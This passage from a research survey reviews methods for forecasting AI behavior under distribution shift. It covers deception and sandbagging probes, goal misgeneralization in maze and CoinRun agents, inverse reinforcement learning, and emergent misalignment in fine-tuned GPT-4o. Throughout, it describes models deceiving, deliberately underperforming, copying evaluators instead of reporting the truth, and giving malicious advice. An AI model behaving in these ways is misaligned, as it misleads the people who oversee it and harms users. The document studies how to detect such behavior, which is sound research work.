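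A feature with a strong causal effect doesn't always predict behavior well. Features with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but the relation disappeared as that accuracy approached 100%. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always read the two price bounds correctly but make mistakes later, when it compares them with the price.

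The most important limit for the invariance criterion is that the researchers chose their features using interventions on familiar inputs, not by looking for features whose relation to the answer was the same in several environments. The result supports the idea behind the criterion, that causes remain informative when conditions change, but it doesn't show that comparing environments would have found those causes.

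### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a different problem, predicting when a model is right about whether a program is correct. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers found a six-dimensional subspace that controlled this verdict. For counterfactual simulation, they copied the subspace's value from one judgment into 16 others.

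In one test, the predictors were trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and applied to programs in another of the three. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on all activations in a layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
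| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

The original finding held for Qwen3-Coder. The three trained methods performed equally well in the original language, but the two causal methods' performance dropped much less in a new one. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.06. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better.

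Transfer between benchmarks was harder. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use software libraries. When Campos and colleagues trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, all three trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5, worse than confidence at 0.552. When they trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to confidence at 0.669. Causal features may therefore have an advantage only under fairly mild shifts, though two models are not much evidence.

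In the same study, the learned subspace for Qwen3-Coder scored 0.70 to 0.75 in new languages, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for random subspaces of the same size, so using fewer dimensions does not explain the gain. Intervention had helped find the features, but patching the subspace did not measurably improve the forecast over simply reading it.

In gpt-oss, the subspaces that most reliably controlled the verdict were the least useful for value probing. Where interventions succeeded 91% to 95% of the time, value probing scored 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than with random subspaces. Value probing scored higher at layers where interventions succeeded only 54% to 64% of the time. A subspace can control whether the model says "Yes" without containing much information about whether that answer is right.

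Much of the advantage for Qwen3-Coder came from recognizing hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62. The advantage also disappeared when they predicted whether the program itself was correct, which makes sense because they had chosen the subspace for its effect on the verdict.

### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

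Work on small models comes closer to the coin problem, because it predicts which of two rules a model has learned. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained transformers to judge whether brackets were balanced, using examples that fit more than one rule. A model might check that the brackets are properly nested, or it might only check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Only the second rule would accept ")(".

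A later study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), found that models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings if at least one attention head showed a hierarchical pattern on familiar ones. Single-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and none had such a head. The pattern and related statistics also predicted the behavior of held-out models.

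These forecasts came from observing attention, without any intervention. Kaufmann and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that only causal intervention can explain a model's behavior. The challenge is fair for forecasting, since a feature that reliably correlates with a behavior can be as useful as one that causes it. But learning which features are reliable required many models whose behavior on the unfamiliar strings was already known, and a developer with one large model usually has no such collection. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* also notes that a mechanism can behave so differently on new data that it is hard to find one description that fits both the original and new data.

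### Probes chosen for accuracy alone

Research on deception detection shows what happens when developers choose features without testing their causal role. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a common kind of deception probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The model receives the same factual statement under two system prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations.

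With a standard pair of prompts, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. Natarajan and colleagues then tried many other pairs, some about specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and using the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because they chose each dataset's probe by its score on that same dataset. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could get much of this improvement.

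The necessary information was available despite the poor scores, since probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes likewise had perfect scores on familiar data, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. In one of those datasets, as in the training data, only the system prompt made an answer deceptive, and the best probe scored 0.992. In the other, the content of the answers was deceptive, and the best score was 0.706.

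Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined where a model's activations hold information useful for detecting deception. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) and reports about insider trading. They compared ways of choosing among the activations' 100 main directions of variation (principal components).

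| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

All three probes learned their weights from the role-playing data alone. The best set of directions had only about 15, but finding it required labels from the new dataset, so the last row is an upper limit rather than a forecast. In the middle row, a language model read examples for each direction and judged whether it expressed something general. Choosing directions this way recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging.

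The directions with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set of activations, so a developer would not have improved transfer by keeping only the features that worked best in training. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on any of the directions, so we don't know whether the model uses the ones that transferred.

Sparse autoencoders provide many candidate features, but choosing among them poses a similar problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested features that indicate whether a question is answerable, and their performance on new datasets varied greatly. For some datasets, good features existed, but the standard selection procedure missed them because they were not among the best on the original data.

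### Features chosen for stability across datasets

The invariance criterion suggests one way to choose. Suppose direction A has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.70 on three datasets, while direction B has 0.84, 0.83 and 0.85. Average accuracy favors A (0.86 against 0.84), and stability favors B. A direct test would choose directions by each rule on several datasets and compare them on a dataset that played no part in the choice. (Equal AUROCs are only a rough sign of invariance. A stricter test would check that the same score means the same probability of deception in each dataset.)

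Natarajan and colleagues came close to this design when they selected their best single probe on small samples from three datasets and evaluated it on all ten. But they selected for average performance, so we can't tell from the gain of 0.032 what selecting for stability would have achieved.

The closest evidence comes from research on truthfulness, where earlier studies disagreed about whether models have a general representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes often failed on new tasks, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on factual statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that both findings can be right, because a model can contain both general and specialized truth directions.

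In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user, and on a dataset where the user had asked for false statements. A probe trained on all of these kinds of data together did well on all of them.

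So a direction that works in every dataset exists, even though training on one dataset may not find it, which is encouraging for methods that compare environments. But Ying and colleagues found the direction by training on the pooled data, not by testing for invariance, and they evaluated it on held-out examples of the same kinds. They warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new type of deception. They also cite 2024 work by Liu and colleagues, in which training on more than 40 datasets gave good results on other tasks. That supports using varied data, though here too training could select any direction that improved the probe's average performance.

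Ying and colleagues then tested whether the general direction influences the model's answers. They shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of data raised it by 0.05 on average, while general directions lowered it by 0.07, even though they were the most reliable indicators of truth across different kinds of data.

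A stable relation failed to indicate a cause here, but this seems to be limited evidence against the criterion. Ying and colleagues chose directions that predict whether a statement is true, which is the wrong target for finding causes of the model's answers. The effects were also small, and all the questions were factual. The general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

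*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) identifies a subspace whose values stay nearly the same across paraphrases of a text, then tests it by swapping those values between texts. Swaps between paraphrases hardly changed the model's output, while swaps between texts with different meanings changed it a lot. The first result is almost guaranteed, because replacing a value with a nearly identical one can't do much. The second is better evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't show that the subspace would predict mistakes on a new kind of input.

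Stability across datasets is also weak evidence when the datasets share a flaw. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on history transferred perfectly to geography and science, but the lies in all three subjects followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Testing the probe on a fourth subject with that template would not rule this out.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much adding the right environment can matter. In a simple game, a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one, and more such conversations would not settle which.

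Conversations with rivals are a distinguishing environment, because the two explanations make opposite predictions there. For a Gemma model trained to play the game, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for predicting the truth in conversations with rivals, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu doesn't attribute the whole gain to separating the two explanations. But more data from allies could not have ruled out either explanation. In another part of the study, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals.

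## Can comparing environments reveal which goal an agent has learned?

In the game of allies and rivals, conversations with rivals showed what each probe was tracking. Comparing environments can also show which goal an agent pursues. In that case, the analyst uses the agent's moves as evidence and doesn't need access to its activations.

### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent that earns little reward in a new environment may be pursuing another goal, or it may simply have stopped working. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path *τ* that the agent takes. On one explanation, the agent is maximizing some reward function *R*. On the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule *d* from observations to moves and has no goal. The analyst knows neither *R* nor *d*, so each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by a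 prior probability *η*:

P(*τ* | agent) = Σ P(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

P(*τ* | device) = Σ P(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*).

By this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and P(*τ* | agent) is larger than P(*τ* | device) on average over its paths *τ*. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate goal *R* a probability proportional to P(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), where *η*(*R*) is the goal's prior probability.

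Tests of the definition used simulated paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Paths that led straight to the goal's old location were typically millions of times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Paths that imitated a memorized route, with random steps everywhere else, were about 20 times more likely under the device explanation. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger worlds, and choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard.

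Shah and colleagues' definition depends on what a model can still do, and they provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is stricter. The agent must perform optimally on the intended goal in every training setting. In the new settings, it must perform optimally on a rival goal and very badly on the intended one. Real agents never perform optimally, but the stricter definition makes proofs possible.

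### The experiments of 2022

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, using games with up to 100,000 generated training levels. In CoinRun, they also varied how often they placed the coin randomly during training. Doing so in just 2% of the levels made the agent much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and doing so more often reduced this behavior further.

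In a maze game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the proxy sometimes failed during training.

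In another version, the target was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent could go to either a yellow gem or a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training favored either color or shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the developer wanted.

The keys-and-chests game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys.

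Even the coin agent's proxy goal was harder to identify than it looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that went to the coin's original location, which on ordinary levels is the same as going right. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through. But the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies.

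### The cheese and the corner

Suppose a maze agent always heads for the corner, and an analyst who doesn't know this wants to find out its goal. On each level, the analyst records the agent's first step, the first step of the shortest route to the corner, and the first step of the shortest route to the cheese. The analyst does this in three environments, which differ in how often the two routes begin in the same direction.

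| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and corner lie in the same direction | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| The agent's step matches the cheese direction | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| The agent's step matches the corner direction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent's step has an invariant relation to the corner but not to the cheese, and this difference exposes the proxy goal. In the first environment alone, both relations hold on every level, so the analyst can't tell the goals apart. For an agent that always heads for the cheese, the last two rows would be swapped.

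Invariant causal prediction would give a more cautious result here. The set {corner} passes and {cheese} fails, but the empty set may pass too. If the corner direction is "up" equally often in all three environments, the agent also steps up equally often in each, so the empty set passes and the method returns no cause. A fourth environment with different starting positions would change how often the agent steps up, so the empty set would fail and the method would return the corner.

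An agent can also respond to both features. Suppose it moves toward the corner 80% of the time and toward the cheese 20% of the time when the two directions differ. Its steps then match the corner direction in 100%, 98% and 90% of levels in the three environments, and the cheese direction in 100%, 92% and 60%. Neither feature passes the invariance test alone, so the analyst needs both to predict the agent's steps.

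Shah and colleagues saw such a mixture in a game where an agent collects apples and uses shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but still gave up some apples to keep collecting shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

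### Why a distinguishing environment is essential

In the first maze environment, an agent that heads for the cheese and an agent that heads for the corner take the same steps on every level. They therefore produce the same data, and any test based on that data gives the same result for both. To tell the goals apart by behavior, an analyst needs a distinguishing environment, in which the two goals lead to different moves.

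The number of environments matters less for identifying a goal than for IRM's guarantees, which require more environments as the number of spurious features grows. Comparing environments can separate two goals only if the goals lead to different behavior in at least one of them, and one such environment can be enough.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking for the two unknown values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The sample dialogues fit two goals, asking only for missing values or asking at least one question before answering. These goals produce the same behavior in environments where expressions have one, two or three unknowns, and different behavior only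 where expressions have none.

Distinguishing levels are also easy to miss if they are rare. If they make up 10% of levels, a random sample of 29 levels has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If they make up one level in 100,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 300,000 levels.

### Choosing environments to find a goal

An experimenter who can design the environments needs few of them, at least if the agent is ideal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps a square *y* on the way also gives a smaller reward. The experimenter can find out by adding walls that change the distances to *x* and *y*. If the agent goes to *y* whenever *x* is at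 least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, then *y* is rewarding too, and the distances indicate how much.

They also give a general procedure for an experimenter who can make any move lead anywhere. The experimenter first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best state remains. Keeping the losers instead finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which reveals the state's value. The number of environments grows only with log(*d*/*ε*), where *d* is the number of states and *ε* the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 environments are enough.

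Some harmless ambiguity remains. Amin and Singh treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant added to every reward or a change of units, because neither difference ever changes what the agent does.

An experimenter who can only build walls is less able to narrow down the reward function. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze had an error above 5. When several mazes can be used, Amin and Singh recommend choosing them one at a time, each time picking the maze that is sure to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They prove that this takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

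An agent that sometimes makes worse moves reveals more about its goal, because the probabilities of its moves show how much it prefers one to another. One environment still isn't enough to identify the reward function, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the agent's behavior provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves *n* undetermined. For example, with 100 squares and four moves, there are 400 unknowns and only 300 independent probabilities. A second, sufficiently different environment can determine the rest, up to a constant.

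*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds an easily checked condition for whether the environments differ enough. It also gives conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward function is still ambiguous. An analyst may therefore be able to forecast behavior without knowing every detail of the goal.

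These results all assume that the agent acts well according to the same reward function in every environment. A trained network may not, because it chooses actions using the features it learned in training, and those actions may fit one goal in some environments and a different goal in others. Observing the agent in a second environment is still useful for learning how it behaves there, but may not reveal a goal that holds in a third.

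### How much past behavior can exclude

Even an analyst who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its behavior in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world rates best. The paper assumes that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the training environment, a property it calls grounding. The analyst sees the circumstances, decisions and outcomes, but not the model. The analyst can rule out a decision in the new environment if every model that fits the data rates some alternative higher.

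One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half. The AI then moves to a population in which another drug gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had healthy blood pressure anyway. For the other 60%, the analyst can't tell from the training data how well either treatment would work at healthy blood pressure, because something else about these patients may affect both their blood pressure and their response. The AI's model may therefore put the success rate anywhere from 40% to 100% for A and from 20% to 80% for B. The advantage of A over B lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, so the analyst can't rule out either treatment.

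The same reasoning shows when a forecast becomes possible. Suppose a share *p* of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. A would then work for at least *p* of the new population, and B for at most 1 − *p*/2. The AI is certain to prefer A if *p* > 1 − *p*/2, which requires more than two-thirds of the training patients to resemble the new ones.

Grounding in several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions, because the AI's model has to fit them all. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, no amount of past behavior rules out any decision. So knowing what will change in deployment is as important as having plenty of data.

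Goal misgeneralization adds another unknown, since the AI may be maximizing a proxy for the outcome that the analyst measures. Bellot and colleagues suppose that whenever the outcome is good, the proxy is also good with probability at least *α*, for every treatment and blood pressure. The advantage of A is then at least

*α* × P(healthy blood pressure and success with A) − 1.

With *α* = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, compared with −0.40 when the AI's goal is known.

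*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* remarks that this covers only proxies that stay correlated with the intended goal under the shift. Bellot and colleagues had already said that their bounds don't require knowing how the two are related in the new environment. Both claims can be true, because the bound relies on training cases that resemble the new environment. The coin agent has no such cases, so the probability in the formula is zero and the bound is −1, the lowest possible value, however reliably the coin was at the right end in training.

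### When nobody can grade the distinguishing cases

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where different goals fit training equally well, like reaching the coin and reaching the right end. The paper mainly applies the idea to honesty. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and an engineer grades its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the agent may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would conclude. These goals lead to different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

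In this case, some inputs would distinguish the goals, but the engineer can't recognize the right answers to them. The paper's general result about tied goals therefore applies, and training may produce an agent that copies the evaluator. The outcome is worse if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, because then every agent that is optimal under all shifts copies the evaluator.

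An agent trained with perfect feedback may learn to copy the evaluator, but it doesn't have to, and the biases of real training might make this more or less likely. The result covers only training that depends on behavior alone, and the proofs assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Developers can avoid part of the problem by planting bugs, because they then know the right answer without having to find the bug. However, this separates the two goals only for the kinds of bug they think to plant.

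### Training on the levels where goals disagree

For the coin agent, the two goals have exactly the same best policies only if the coin is always in its usual place. A single level with the coin elsewhere is enough to distinguish the goals in principle, but it may have almost no effect on training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how the outcome of training depends on the share of these levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

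They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than *C*. The definition is deliberately one-sided because it is meant to capture whether training on the level can discourage pursuit of the proxy.

Suppose that a share *α* of the training levels are distinguishing, that all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops at a policy whose average return is within *ε* of the best. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, that policy may pursue the proxy goal on every level. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner on 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so a developer who accepts 99% of the best return might never notice that the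 mouse is pursuing the proxy goal.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that selects levels with high regret. The regret of a policy *π* on a level is

the best possible return on the level − the return of *π*.

On a level with the cheese far from the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret close to 1, so the adversary selects such levels more often until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. The adversary needs no information about the proxy. It also avoids mazes where walls cut off the cheese, because no policy could do better there, so the regret is zero. An adversary that selected levels for low return instead would waste training on these mazes.

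Idealized training of this kind can't misgeneralize within the given set of levels. The proof is short if the agent can see which level it is on. In that case, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of this minimum has a regret of at most *ε* on each level, and therefore on any mixture of those levels in deployment.

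Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one between 0.001% and 10%. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on randomly drawn levels, learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues needed only 2% in CoinRun, so the threshold depends on the task.

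One adversary draws levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. A second also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. When the cheese was usually in the corner, both led the agent to learn the right goal with only 1% of levels distinguishing. When the second adversary used the exact best possible return, the agent learned the right goal in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested.

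In most real tasks, the adversary would not know the best possible return exactly and would have to estimate it, for instance from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. This failed in the version of keys and chests, where the agent rarely did well by chance on distinguishing levels. The adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret, and training with the more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

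The adversary also has to encounter a distinguishing level before it can favor such levels. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the adversary could not find any when their initial share was zero. When edits could move the cheese away from the corner, training could succeed even from a share of zero. This approach works if the developer's editing tools can create distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. Both conditions are easier to meet in a maze than for a language model.

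A developer could run the same search on a finished agent to find environments that distinguish between possible goals, rather than to train it. On the levels with the highest regret, the developer would then see the mouse head for the corner instead of the cheese. Unlike this search, comparing the direction of the mouse's steps across environments doesn't require a reward function, but someone has to think of the cheese and the corner as possible goals first.

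### Predicting goals from training history

If the training environments don't distinguish between two goals, finding out which one an agent has learned requires information from another source. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) gets this information from other agents with known training histories.

The agents learned to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then had a second stage of training with a different object. The first analysis covered 108 agents, each with its own training history, and the second covered 298, some of which also saw a distractor object that earned no reward. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs, and each pair was a separate test environment with 100 episodes.

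The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing *A* over *B* depends only on the difference between their scores. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Training did not require this consistency, and it gives some support to the assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that one set of values can explain behavior in many environments.

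Shape usually influenced the choices more than color did. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. If both stages shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

To predict such effects, the researchers represent a 4.8-million-parameter agent with ten numbers, one for each color or shape. An object's value is a weighted sum of the numbers for its features. Each training stage moves the numbers just far enough for the goal object to reach a fixed value. In a simplified version with equal weights, suppose all the numbers start at zero and the fixed value is 2.

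- Training on a red cross gives red 1 and cross 1.
- Further training on a red ring starts from a value of 1, because the agent already values red. The missing 1 is split equally between the two features, which gives red 1.5 and ring 0.5. Cross stays at 1.

In a maze with a black cross and a black ring, this agent would choose the cross in about 62% of the episodes in which it reaches either one, even though its most recent training rewarded a ring. Training it in the opposite order would make it prefer the ring.

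The full model also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how training on one feature affects another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. It also generalized from agents trained without distractors to agents trained with them, and it outperformed every alternative the researchers tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

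This approach forecasts an agent's behavior in distinguishing environments without testing that agent there. It still depends on such environments, because fitting the model required observing many similar agents choose between pairs of objects in them. Brown and Young also knew in advance that color and shape were the relevant features, and they used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. The developer of a large language model has a much longer training history to describe, few comparable models, and no agreed list of the features that the model's goals might be about. A single agent's activations may also provide evidence about its goal, and researchers have studied maze agents this way too.

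## Do internal features explain how behavior changes in unfamiliar situations?

Brown and Young predicted an agent's preferences from the training histories of similar agents. A developer who has only one agent can study its internals instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

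### What attracts the mouse

When the cheese was in other places, this mouse went to it in some mazes and toward the corner in others. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the walking distance. The mouse seems more likely to go to the cheese when it is close in a straight line, even if walls make the route long.

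The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. By eye, the researchers found eleven channels with high values where the cheese is. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their values with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves mostly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

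When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. They scored each redirection by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path. For example, three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 score the cube root of 0.27, or about 0.65. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing the one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must have other cheese-tracking parts that the researchers didn't find.

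The eleven channels show where the cheese is but not whether the mouse will pursue it, so an analyst who read only these channels would not know which way the mouse will turn. When the researchers copied in values from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored that location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The relation between the channels and the mouse's moves also depends on where the cheese is, and the training mazes covered only a small share of the possible locations.

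Two edits to the activations each worked in only one direction. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "corner" vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. An analyst who had tried only one direction could have dismissed a feature that affects behavior.

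This study explains a change in behavior that Langosco and colleagues had already observed. Its best forecast of the mouse's choice, at 82.4%, used distances measured on the maze rather than activations. The activations added a way to intervene, by making the network respond as if there were cheese somewhere it had never been in training.

### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit at least two mechanisms. The model could have learned to write insecure code when a user asks for code, or to act like a malicious character in general. Both mechanisms would produce insecure code in response to coding requests, but they can be told apart by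 asking the model ordinary questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, one model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character.

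To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. On 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, they measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 most relevant candidates and steered the model with each one:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one token, *d* is the feature's direction and *α* is the strength. They kept the ten features that most increased misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

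The strongest of the ten features is active on lines spoken by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text. Amplifying a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also brings out the rest of that character's behavior.

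### From one dataset to another

In GPT-4o, a feature found with one kind of bad data also largely governed behavior after training on another kind. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the fields. That separation partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose the feature, since they ranked candidates by their average increase over nine misaligned models. But they report that a single misaligned model was enough to bring the same features to the top.

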